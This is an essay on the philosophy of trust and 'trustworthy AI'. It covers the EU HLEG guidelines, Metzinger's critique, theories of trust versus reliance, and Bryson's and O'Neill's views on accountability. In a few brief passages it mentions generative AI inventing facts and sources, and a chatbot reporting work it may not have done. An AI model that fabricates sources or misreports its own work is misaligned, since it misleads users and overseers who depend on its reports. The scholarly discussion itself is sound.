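# Can machines be trusted, or only relied upon? Philosophical critiques of "trustworthy AI"

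## Trust, reliance and the label "trustworthy AI"

Governments, companies and researchers use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that meets certain legal, ethical and technical standards. Several philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust holds between agents, who can honour or betray it. Others answer that this view of trust is too narrow, and that a machine can deserve trust.

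The wording matters in practice because policymakers now use it. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, lists American, Chinese and European initiatives that base legislation on the concept. He links the phrase's popularity to guidelines from the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG).

### What the guidelines ask people to trust

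The HLEG circulated a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page defines trustworthy AI as lawful (it respects applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values), and robust, both technically and in its social environment. The group divided this into seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 it added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

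Some of these, such as accuracy and reproducibility, are properties of a machine that an engineer can measure. But accountability requires audits, redress and someone who answers for the outcome, which only people and institutions can provide. The definition therefore covers both the machine and those responsible for it.

The group's account of what people should trust contains the same mixture. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed the technology, the laws and norms that govern it, and the way businesses and public bodies manage it. Freiman reports that the philosopher Mark Ryan finds three objects of trust in the final text: the technology itself, the people and organisations behind it, and the "socio-technical system", which is the machine together with the people, rules and institutions around it. The final text extends the demand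 for trustworthiness to "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context".

The glossary in the group's draft had an entry for trustworthy AI but none for trust. In the final version, the group concedes that trust is not usually "a property ascribed to machines", but says people should be able to trust that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and also to trust everyone involved in making and running them.

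This reply concedes some ground to the critics, because neither trusting *that* a system is robust nor trusting its makers amounts to trusting the machine. The first is a belief about the system, like trusting that a bridge is sound, and the second is trust in people. Yet the group had written in its draft that people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only "if they can trust the technology", and on Ryan's reading the technology was still on the list of things to be trusted in 2019. The critics object to this claim that the technology itself can be trusted.

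### Metzinger's two charges

The best-known attack came from Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at Mainz and a member of the HLEG. He published a newspaper article in the week the guidelines appeared, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* page carries extracts. Metzinger called the idea of a trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also objected on political grounds. Freiman quotes him calling the phrase "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers", and Metzinger argued that debates about ethics served to decorate an investment strategy. Later that month, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he added that technology firms were paying for academic work on ethics to look active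 and stall real regulation.

The two charges are independent, because a company could build its advertising on a coherent phrase and a committee could adopt a muddled one in good faith. Metzinger joined them with the example of an untrustworthy corporation or government that acquires good, robust AI and then behaves unethically to greater effect. This is a fair warning against any label that a product can earn on technical tests alone. It is less damaging to the guidelines as written, because a system used for unethical ends would fail the second part of the definition.

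The conceptual charge is also too strong, since the HLEG gave "trustworthy AI" an intelligible definition and the phrase is therefore not strictly nonsense. Critics can still object that the ordinary word "trustworthy" implies something that "lawful, ethical and robust" does not cover.

The political charge has some support in the group's draft, where it wrote that it wanted to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI" and that an ethical approach would win users' trust and so speed the uptake of the technology. The further claim that industry *invented* the phrase is unconfirmed. Freiman looked for the term's origin and could not find it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) endorsed Metzinger's remarks about "ethical white-washing". The two had worked together on passages for the guidelines that the group left out of the final text, so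 both wrote with inside knowledge and also with a grievance.

Metzinger was not proud of the guidelines, which were a compromise, but he still called them "the best in the world on the subject" and noted that the United States and China had nothing comparable. A year later, he and a fellow member, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* for Tagesspiegel Background. They repeated that there are fundamental problems with calling a technology trustworthy, as opposed to the people who use it, but in the same paragraph they described the Commission's emphasis on trustworthiness as "ethically laudable". They also wrote that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI", which makes sense as a criticism only if "Trustworthy AI" refers to a real standard.

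### Trust and mere reliance

Metzinger asserted in the article that only humans can be trustworthy, without arguing for it. The argument comes from an older philosophical literature that has little to do with computers. Its usual starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which she asked what separates trusting people from merely relying on them.

Baier considers a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there, perhaps counting on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off. "We can still rely where we no longer trust", she writes. In her view, the customers no longer rely on other people's good will towards them. They now depend on the poisoner's fear, and one can similarly depend on another person's habits or greed without trusting that person.

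The difference between trust and reliance shows when someone fails us. Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he overslept one morning, Baier says, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had depended on his habits rather than his good will towards them. Later philosophers turned this remark into a test for telling trust from mere reliance, which is whether a failure could betray us or only disappoint us.

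Karen Jones (1996) says she can rely on her computer not to destroy her documents and on her old car to get her from one place to another, but she holds that one can trust only things that have wills, since only they can have good will. In a passage that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she concludes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". By "artificial" agents Jones meant firms and government bodies, which have wills on a generous interpretation, rather than AI systems. Still, she requires agency, not humanity, so her condition is weaker than Metzinger's and leaves open whether some future machine could qualify.

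Katherine Hawley (2014) kept the distinction between trust and reliance but did not explain it by good will. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but if one day there is nothing left, you have no complaint. Now suppose you both enjoy eating together, the colleague describes tomorrow's menu, and you say how much you look forward to it. If the colleague then brings nothing, you may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. You depend on the food equally in both cases, and the colleague may be equally fond of you in both. Hawley explains the difference by the commitment the colleague made in the second case. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it.

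Hawley's account also covers distrust, which earlier accounts tended to neglect. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (Garcia Martinez, 2021) gives the example of friends who do not buy someone champagne five days a week. The person does not rely on them for champagne, but it would be odd, even cruel, to call this distrust. The account applies to AI sceptics as well as enthusiasts. If machines make no commitments, a person who refuses to use a faulty system is declining to rely on it, not distrusting it.

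One limit of the betrayal test is therapeutic trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats as a possible exception. For example, parents leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting a mess, but hoping this will make the teenager more responsible. If the teenager does make a mess, the parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed, yet it seems right to say that they trusted the teenager.

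A second limit matters more here. The test sorts the clear cases well, but it cannot settle the disputed case of machines without a theory of what trust adds to reliance. It concerns which reaction is *fitting*, not which one people have. Drivers curse cars that will not start, but no one concludes that the cars have wronged them. A survey in which users reported feeling betrayed by a chatbot would therefore not show that they had trusted it in Baier's sense. Nor does the test give anyone who already believes that some machines merit trust a reason to share the intuition that betrayal is out of place.

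### Three accounts of trust

Ryan sorts theories of trust into affective, normative and rational accounts. We can use Baier's shop example to compare them by asking whether a customer trusts a shopkeeper if she buys food from him every week and eats it without a second thought.

On the affective account, a customer trusts a shopkeeper if she counts on his good will, expecting him to throw out spoiled meat partly because he would not want her to fall ill. If she learned that he checks the dates only to protect his profits, she would have to conclude that her trust was misplaced, even though the food was always safe. Baier herself thought that trust and reliance usually mix, so that a customer relies on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trusts him to wish her no harm.

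Critics doubt that trust requires good will. A traveller buying lunch in a strange town can trust the seller without thinking about the seller's feelings towards her, and Onora O'Neill has pointed out that patients may trust a doctor for professionalism alone. Counting on good will also does not seem to be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster counts on his victim's good will without trusting her.

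On the normative account, the customer trusts the shopkeeper if she holds that he *ought* to sell safe food and would blame him for failing to. He must be under an obligation and able to answer for it, but he need not care about her and may be in business only for the money. Viehoff (2023) places Hawley's theory in this family. It fits the shop well because, on Hawley's broad notion of commitment, a person can take on a commitment through a role, without a spoken promise. The standing worry about accounts based on moral obligation is that they moralise trust too much by demanding a moral motive where people often seem content without one.

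On the rational account, the customer trusts the shopkeeper if the evidence leads her to predict that his food will be safe. Her evidence is that he has sold to her for ten years, she has never been ill, and a scandal would ruin him. His motive matters only as evidence of what he will do. The objection is that this describes only reliance, since the customer would also count as trusting a vending machine with an equally good record.

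Russell Hardin (2002) tried to distinguish trust from mere prediction while still basing it on self-interest. On his view, the shopkeeper is trustworthy if he makes the customer's interests part of his own because he wants to keep her business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a counterexample in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual fantasies. He serves most of their interests to maintain the relationship, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

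Whether the vending machine refutes the rational account depends on what counts as trust. Paul Faulkner (2011), as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts two kinds. Predictive trust is relying on someone or something and believing that they will perform. Faulkner considers this real trust, though a failure warrants only disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the trusted party ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason. (Despite its name, this is closer to the normative account than to Baier's.) If Faulkner is right, someone can correctly say that she trusts her car, and a machine could be trustworthy in the predictive sense. The problem with the label "trustworthy AI" would then be ambiguity, because a company could earn it in the predictive sense while customers understood it in the affective sense. Ryan disagrees with Faulkner,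 and his case against trusting machines depends on the claim that prediction without good will or obligation should not count as trust.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, the one who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) uses cases from medicine and the study of prejudice to show that either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, since they did not know she was unqualified, but she did not deserve their trust. Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people whose word others discount out of prejudice, addresses the opposite error. A patient who dismisses a qualified psychiatrist's diagnosis because of the psychiatrist's race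 or sex withholds trust from someone who has earned it.

To be trustworthy is, roughly, to deserve trust, and the critics' argument depends on this link. If trust is an attitude that makes no sense towards machines, no machine can deserve it, so none can be trustworthy. A defender of the label can deny that trust requires an agent, or can treat "trustworthy" as a technical term that no longer means deserving trust.

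The second course is awkward for the HLEG, which wanted AI to be both trustworthy and trusted. Its seven requirements concern trustworthiness, and it expected that meeting them would produce the trust it hoped would encourage uptake. The Alemi case shows that trust and trustworthiness do not always go together. For this reason, O'Neill argues that the aim should be to help people judge trustworthiness well, not to raise the general level of trust. Experiments on users are needed to find out whether an official label helps or hinders that judgement.

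## Whether a machine can meet the conditions of trust

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, supplied an argument for Metzinger's claim that machines cannot be trustworthy. He drew five conditions of trust from the philosophical literature and checked AI against each of them. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person trusts someone or something to do a task only if she is confident that it will do it, believes it is competent, is vulnerable if it fails, could be open to betrayal by it, and thinks it will act from the right motive.
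2. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability.
3. Only a full moral agent can betray anyone, and AI is not one.
4. The right motive is either goodwill towards the trustor (the affective account) or a commitment to do what one ought to do (the normative account).
5. AI cannot act from goodwill, because it feels nothing.
6. AI cannot act from a normative commitment, because no one can properly hold it responsible.
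7. AI does satisfy the rational account, but that account leaves out betrayal and motive, and so describes reliance.
8. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it, and a thing that no one can properly trust cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan readily accepts that AI meets some of the conditions of trust. Half of the 1,000 Americans in one survey said they were fearful about AI, but confidence can change, and people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Engineers can improve AI's competence, as they did when they turned the weak chess programs of the early 1990s into ones that beat champions. People are plainly vulnerable to AI when it drives their cars or decides on their insurance claims.

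Ryan discusses betrayal using an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani. A man in a self-driving car orders its robot chauffeur to run a red light because his wife needs to reach a hospital. The robot refuses, and the man feels let down. But Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming meant it could not freely have done anything else.

Ryan follows Karen Jones on goodwill. A trustworthy friend keeps a secret because he cares about the person who told him and because he knows she is counting on him. Ryan argues that nothing matters to a machine that cannot feel satisfaction or suffering, even if engineers give it goals and a convincing imitation of emotion. The normative account requires a trustee who understands what others expect, can choose whether to do it, and is a suitable target for blame. Such a trustee must sometimes break a trust,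 for example by calling the police when a friend confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement.

Several of the five conditions describe the trustor's state of mind. A user can believe that her chatbot cares about her, and so has the right motive, whether or not it does. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. His conclusion is therefore best read as saying that trust in AI is always a mistake, not that it never happens. If his argument is sound, this is still enough to rule out trustworthy AI.

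### Is the rational account a kind of trust?

Ryan's reason for dismissing the rational account looks circular. He excludes it because it ignores betrayal and motive, but its defenders think trust requires neither. His initial definition also implies that people could trust AI. It gives three ways to meet the motive condition, and one of them is that the motive does not matter. He also says that the conditions come in degrees and that a relationship needs "many" of them to count as trust, and AI meets three of the five.

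Ryan does have independent reasons, including Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. (The employer in the counterexample to Hardin had a different motive.) Women who know this can rely on him, but it seems wrong to say that they trust him. Ryan argues that the rational account implies that they do, because it is based only on the employer's past behavior.

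A defender of the rational account can reply that the employer's motive is evidence, since his good conduct will probably end when the sanctions do. The example also concerns someone who could respect the women and does not, whereas a program that reads X-rays has no better motive that it fails to act on. The case shows that motives matter to trust between people, but not that trust is impossible where there are no motives.

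Ryan takes a better argument from Onora O'Neill's *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002). O'Neill observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but we do not expect them to agree about whether to trust that person. Two patients can study a surgeon's record and agree on her success rate, yet one may trust her to operate while the other does not. People can also trust someone more than the record supports, as when they make peace with enemies who have broken their word before. If O'Neill is right, trusting someone cannot be the same as judging them reliable.

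But people's decisions to rely vary in the same way. Two skydivers may agree that a parachute opens 99 times in 100, yet only one may be willing to jump. O'Neill's observation separates trust only from a *judgement* of reliability, while Ryan needs to separate it from a *decision* to rely, and for that he has to fall back on betrayal and motive. He does not simply assume his conclusion, but neither of these independent reasons establishes it.

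Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, agree that the rational account struggles to separate trust from reliance. They propose keeping two concepts, one for trust in people and another for trust in AI. The concept for AI replaces goodwill with ethical standards such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, object that people, not algorithms, must meet some of these standards, including accountability.

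### What general-purpose agents change

Ryan limited his paper to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because the HLEG had the same focus and general AI was "still speculative" in 2020. A single model can now write software, draft a contract and work through a long task with little supervision. This weakens some of his supporting claims more than it weakens his premises.

He wrote that artificial agents act on criteria and rules set by their developers, and that any emotion they display is "a pre-defined and programmed response". This describes language models poorly, because they learn their behaviour from data and often surprise their makers. Tavani's reason for excusing the robot chauffeur is also weaker for language models, because no programmer writes a rule for each refusal. Agents can also consider what users need and decline harmful requests, which at least resembles the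 judgement Ryan requires of someone who learns about a kidnapping.

Being able to do a wider range of tasks does not refute the premise that AI feels nothing, because it is evidence of ability, and rejecting the premise requires evidence about feeling. Ryan had already allowed that a machine might act as intelligently as a person without caring about anything.

The premise about responsibility also holds up, although Ryan's main defence does not establish it. He argues that companies must not escape blame by pointing to a machine's autonomy, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but it does not show that the car could not also be to blame. A hospital can be held responsible for a negligent surgeon who is also at fault. A more direct defence is that blame has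 no point unless it can matter to whoever receives it. (Companies have no feelings either, but their members do, and companies can pay compensation.) On this reading, the normative premise partly depends on the affective one, because blame cannot matter to a machine if nothing does.

Hawley requires a trustee to have a commitment, and language models can produce the words of a promise. Song and colleagues draw on the Confucian virtue of *xin*, or trustworthiness, to argue that the words are not enough. *Xin* involves keeping one's word, but also judging when to do so. Someone who has promised to help a friend, and then learns that the friend has committed murder, should withhold the help. To have this virtue, a model that imitates a promise would need its own ethical understanding and commitment. The example resembles Ryan's kidnapping case, so the demand for a trustee with moral judgement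 is not unique to Western philosophy.

### Obligations that come from functions

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that a thing can be trustworthy without feelings or a conscience. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), they restate and defend their view that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. For example, someone who is trustworthy to pick up the children from school is disposed to meet her obligation to do so. On this view, goodwill may make a person more trustworthy, but it is not necessary.

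Kelp and Simion argue that this account can include machines, even though machines do not seem to have obligations, because functions also create norms. The heart's function is to pump blood, so it *should* beat at a certain rate and, when properly connected to arteries and veins, pump blood by doing so. AI systems have functions too. Song and colleagues explain that a function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. A system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to do what its function requires, in the way its designers intended.

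Kelp and Simion also reply to the betrayal test. They borrow Hawley's distinction between predicting that a colleague will bring food and being entitled to expect it of him. They argue that if norms create that entitlement, then the norms of a machine's function entitle its users to expect things of it, and in that sense it could betray them. Anyone who denies this has to explain why people so readily say they trust their own new car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck.

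The philosopher Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige anything to perform it. Kelp and Simion reply that the norm to perform a function applies only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that no one ever installs violates no obligation. Their reply explains when the norm applies, but not why it is an obligation. A heart that fails to pump blood is defective, but no one thinks it has wronged its owner. If a machine "should" work only in the sense that a heart should, an untrustworthy machine is just a defective one. Critics such as Ryan could accept that and call the machine unreliable rather than untrustworthy.

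J. Adam Carter raised a different problem, which Kelp and Simion discuss at length. Some AI systems have the function of representing the world accurately, but YouTube's recommender does not, because its makers optimised it to keep people watching. If only the function of representing things accurately creates the relevant obligations, the recommender is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, which both sides find implausible. If any function can create them, a recommender that was perfect at keeping people watching would be as trustworthy as a machine could be, even if it did so by spreading conspiracy theories.

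Kelp and Simion accept the second result and argue that it is not a problem. On their view, the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories or doing the right thing, because those are not its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He does something much worse than promoting conspiracy theories, but he is still a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms may give people reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but on this view those norms do not affect how trustworthy it is.

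The comparison is consistent, but the account leaves out whether the people affected have reason to trust the machine. The gang member is trustworthy *to the gang*, but his victim has no reason to trust him. Similarly, the recommender does what the company wants, but the viewer is the one who needs to know whether to trust it. Under the HLEG's definition, a system that harmed its users in this way would not be trustworthy, because it would fail the requirement to be ethical. Kelp and Simion show that "trustworthy AI" can have a coherent meaning, but a machine could be trustworthy in their sense and still work against its users.

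Kelp and Simion also argue that AI can diagnose some cancers better than doctors can, and that people will lose out if they do not trust it, so a theory of trust should allow such systems to be trustworthy. This is a reason to want people to use good diagnostic tools, but it does not show that trust is the right attitude to them, since evidence of accuracy might persuade patients to rely on the tools without trusting them. Kelp and Simion respond that people may refuse to rely on what they do not trust, but that is a claim about psychology, not about what trust is.

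### Trust without questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes trust in objects without appealing to obligation. For Nguyen, to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. The first layer of this attitude is a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform, and the second is a disposition to deflect questions about whether it will.

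Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on the rope for her life. She may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until they are bored. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen describes this as a change from reliance to trust, although the climber depended on the rope just as much at the start.

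The example also bears on O'Neill's argument. Two beginners can have the same evidence about a rope, yet only one may manage to stop questioning it. If disagreement among people with the same evidence is a mark of trust, then climbers can trust a rope, even though it has no will.

The account also distinguishes trust, distrust and the absence of both, as Hawley thought any theory of trust should. A walker trusts the pavement if she does not think about it, and one uneven slab will not change that. She distrusts icy ground if she tests every step. On an ordinary hiking path, she may neither trust nor distrust the ground, and react to bumps when she meets them.

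Nguyen accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust, and argues that objects can betray us in a non-moral sense. People speak of being betrayed by a failing memory or by the ground in an earthquake. In his view, taking an unquestioning attitude toward a thing makes it part of how we think and act, so its failure is like the failure of one of our own parts. He would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed. He does not claim that the steering deserves moral criticism, and he presents this unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents.

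Because of that concession, Nguyen and Ryan disagree about less than it first appears. Both can accept that a car has no goodwill and is not to blame for a crash. Ryan thinks "trust" is therefore the wrong word, while Nguyen thinks "reliance" fails to distinguish the anxious beginner from the experienced climber. Nguyen has the better case on that point, since the two climbers do differ and Ryan's two categories don't capture the difference.

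However, explaining what trust is does not settle what deserves it, and a machine that invites an unquestioning attitude may be especially undeserving of one. Nguyen warns of a new kind of gullibility, in which people build a technology into their thinking too quickly. Someone who never questions Google Search lets it direct her attention, and its operators can change how it works without her noticing.

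### The ability to distrust a machine

Zanotti and colleagues point out that, if the critics are right, calling an AI system untrustworthy makes no more sense than giving a number a colour. Viehoff considers this a serious drawback of the critics' argument. He asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, rather than what the word "trust" already means.

He first supposes that everyone uses the same concept of trust and knows which one it is, and he finds neither kind of account clearly better. Agent-only accounts better explain why Kant's neighbours did not trust him. On Nguyen's account, they did trust him if they set their clocks by him unquestioningly. But Nguyen's account is more useful for deciding how far to build a device into one's life.

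In practice people mix the concepts. Ryan worries that they will call AI trustworthy and then credit it with human qualities or excuse its makers. Viehoff replies that teaching people a broader concept of trust could also remove the confusion. He adds that accounts on which only agents can be trusted limit people's ability to distrust machines, because people can then only decline to rely on them. Many people have little choice about using technology they do not understand, from large companies whose aims may differ from theirs. Distrust lets them keep an emotional distance and even feel anger or resentment. He thinks this probably matters more than the risk of misplaced trust, but admits that this depends partly on effects that are hard to predict.

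A critic can reply that people remain free to distrust the company and call its machine unreliable. That reply works for a machine that breaks down, but less well for Carter's recommender, which does exactly what its makers want. The recommender is not unreliable, and in Kelp and Simion's sense it is trustworthy at its task. A viewer may distrust the company, but she also has reason to be wary of each recommendation, and "distrust" is the natural word for that wariness. Viehoff sees some advantage in Philip Nickel's middle position, that people can expect a machine to serve its purpose but should direct their blame at its designer.

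### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers have not settled whether machines can meet the conditions of trust. Tacca's *Can AI systems be trusted?* (2025) calls the question "a central open problem in AI epistemology" and reviews three alternatives to the standard view that only agents can be trusted. Tacca thinks the alternatives fit everyday language and policy debates better, while the standard view protects the ethical features of trust but misdescribes how people engage with AI. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "trust" to machines only by analogy, as part of a network that includes people.

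Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the most basic kind of trust comes before any justified belief, and that we can have it in objects and our surroundings as well as in people. This supports Nguyen's account of what trust is, but Coliva sets aside the question of what makes something trustworthy. Philosophers also disagree about what evidence trust in AI requires. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that a good track record can justify trust in a system that no one can explain, against Fan's objection that the system's opacity rules this out.

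In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that people can trust objects such as parachutes, but argues that generative AI does not deserve trust as a source of information. To deserve the kind of trust we place in a person, he says, an informant must at least believe what it tells us. He uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but might feel betrayed if they learned that she was a creationist. Pritchard thinks generative AI is even further from being trustworthy than she is, because it does not understand its own output and so cannot believe or disbelieve it. He acknowledges that some researchers dispute this. The works he cites in support date from 2019 to 2025, so they concern older systems.

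Pritchard's other argument applies whether or not AI understands anything. He holds that trust in objects requires safety as well as reliability, and he calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but no one should trust it, because it could so easily fail. Generative AI is usually accurate, but it sometimes invents facts and sources, then withdraws them as soon as a user objects, so he concludes that its answers are reliable but unsafe.

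This creates a difficulty for Ryan's proposal to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", since a system could be reliable and still be unsafe in this sense. But how easily a system goes wrong varies with the system and the task, so the argument cannot rule out all AI at once. Pritchard leaves open that future systems may pass, though he doubts that agents built on generative AI will. He also accepts that people can already gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output. On Nguyen's account, someone who routinely checks each answer is relying on the system without trusting it.

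## Trusting the people and institutions behind a machine

Few users can check an AI system, so they depend on the people who built, tested and approved it. Ryan concludes that AI ethics should aim for trustworthy organisations instead of trustworthy machines. In support, he quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had reached the same conclusion two years earlier through a different argument.

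### Bryson's two arguments

One of two separate arguments in *No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018), a blog post for the United Nations University, is that trust holds only between peers. To trust a peer is to believe their promises without knowing for certain what they will do. Bryson defines AI as a set of techniques for developing software. Only other software techniques could be its peers, and since these do not trust anything, no one can trust AI.

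This argument needs more support. People who say they trust an AI usually mean a particular product, not the techniques behind it, just as a patient trusts a surgeon rather than surgery. Trust also probably does not require the parties to be peers. Infants' trust in their parents is central to Baier's account, and patients trust doctors who know far more than they do.

Bryson has since given "peer" a more defensible meaning. Her slides for *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026) describe responsibility as something the moral agents of a society assign to each other to uphold that society. Peers in this sense are members of a society who can answer to one another. A doctor and a patient qualify even if their knowledge is very unequal, but an infant still does not.

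The slides sort candidates by whether they can know and carry out the law, and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations meet both conditions. A shell company meets only the first, and most artefacts meet neither. Engineers could make an AI system unique and vulnerable, for example by giving it no backup, but Bryson calls that bad design and thinks people ought to build AI to which they owe nothing. Whether machines are our peers therefore depends partly on how people choose to build them.

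Bryson also argues that no one should *need* to trust an AI system. Engineers can build it so that users know how likely it is to do its task and the people behind it answer for any damage. This argument would hold even if the one about peers failed. Someone who agrees with Nguyen that climbers can trust a rope could still want the rope's manufacturer to keep test records.

Bryson rejects the common objection that AI is too complex or too autonomous for this kind of accountability. She replies that banks and governments consist of people who also learn and act autonomously, and whose brains are harder to inspect than any software. Societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson (2020) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that auditors look for evidence that a company's employees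 followed the right procedures, without examining anyone's synapses. Machine learning can provide similar evidence, because someone chose the algorithm and the training data and decided when the system was good enough to release. Testers can also vary a system's inputs and see how its outputs change, even if no one understands how it works inside.

### Who should answer for the damage

In the post, Bryson says developers should log the code they write, who wrote it, when and why, along with the software libraries, data and hardware they use. They should also test the system before release, document the tests, and monitor the system in use. If it causes harm, the law should hold them liable unless they can prove they took this care, which lawyers call due diligence. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records, rather than on the injured person. Bryson would leave most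 enforcement to local prosecutors, with help from specialist regulators.

Bryson insists that the law should never treat an AI system as a legal person. Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and no one knows how to build an AI that such losses would deter in the same way. In *two minute statement on just ai* (2021), she adds that designers can easily make an artefact ignore any penalty. If AI systems were legal persons, a company could shift its liabilities onto one that no punishment can hurt, which she calls "the ultimate shell company".

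According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the HLEG's policy recommendations also advised governments to assign liability to existing people and companies and warned against creating a separate legal personality for AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality but that all of them should refrain for now.

The best case for personhood concerns AI that has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. If it harms someone, there may be no one left to sue. Maritime law has a precedent for this, since a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. A court could similarly seize the AI system's money to compensate victims, even if the loss did not deter the system. But this argument does not answer Bryson's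 worry about systems with a known maker, and personhood might give makers a reason to disown their products.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) apply the same ideas to government in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because no one can say whether an official or a machine made the decision. They argue that ethics sinks result from design choices about the technology and the institution, and are not an unavoidable effect of AI. An agency can prevent them by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that staff can verify that the system works.

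They also concede that nothing about digital systems guarantees that they will produce the necessary records or keep them unaltered. Bryson therefore argues that people *can* make AI accountable, not that they already do. In her 2026 slides, she says that companies and others often use AI to blur accountability. She also extends her advice there from machines to their makers, writing that we "should not trust powerful agencies" but should build systems that hold them to account.

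### O'Neill on placing trust well

Onora O'Neill doubts that accountability can replace trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, she argues that no guarantee is complete. Auditors check a company's accounts, but then someone has to trust the auditors. Adding another layer of checks only means trusting whoever does the checking, so people must eventually trust someone.

They should therefore try to trust the right people. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. She wants people to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, and to tell them apart by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Some of her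 friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter because they are forgetful.

Accountability can supply evidence for these judgements, but it can also get in the way of the work itself. O'Neill recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, she says that a good system of accountability discourages untrustworthy conduct and gives non-experts evidence they can use. Such evidence would be a useful addition to Bryson's proposals, because a developer's logs might satisfy a court and still mean nothing to a patient deciding whether to accept a machine's diagnosis.

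O'Neill's tests of competence, honesty and reliability apply differently to a machine and to its developer. If a program looks for cancer in breast scans, a hospital can test its competence by comparing its findings with biopsy results, and its reliability by checking whether it does equally well on other scanners and in later years. The test of honesty does not seem to apply, because the program cannot lie, even when its findings are wrong.

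A chatbot is a harder case because it makes statements, including statements about its own work. In her slides, Bryson describes a language model's falsehoods as predictions from a part of the data that holds too little information, rather than as lies. Critics can dispute this, but on either view, if a chatbot reports that it has checked a calculation, someone needs to compare the report with a record of what it did.

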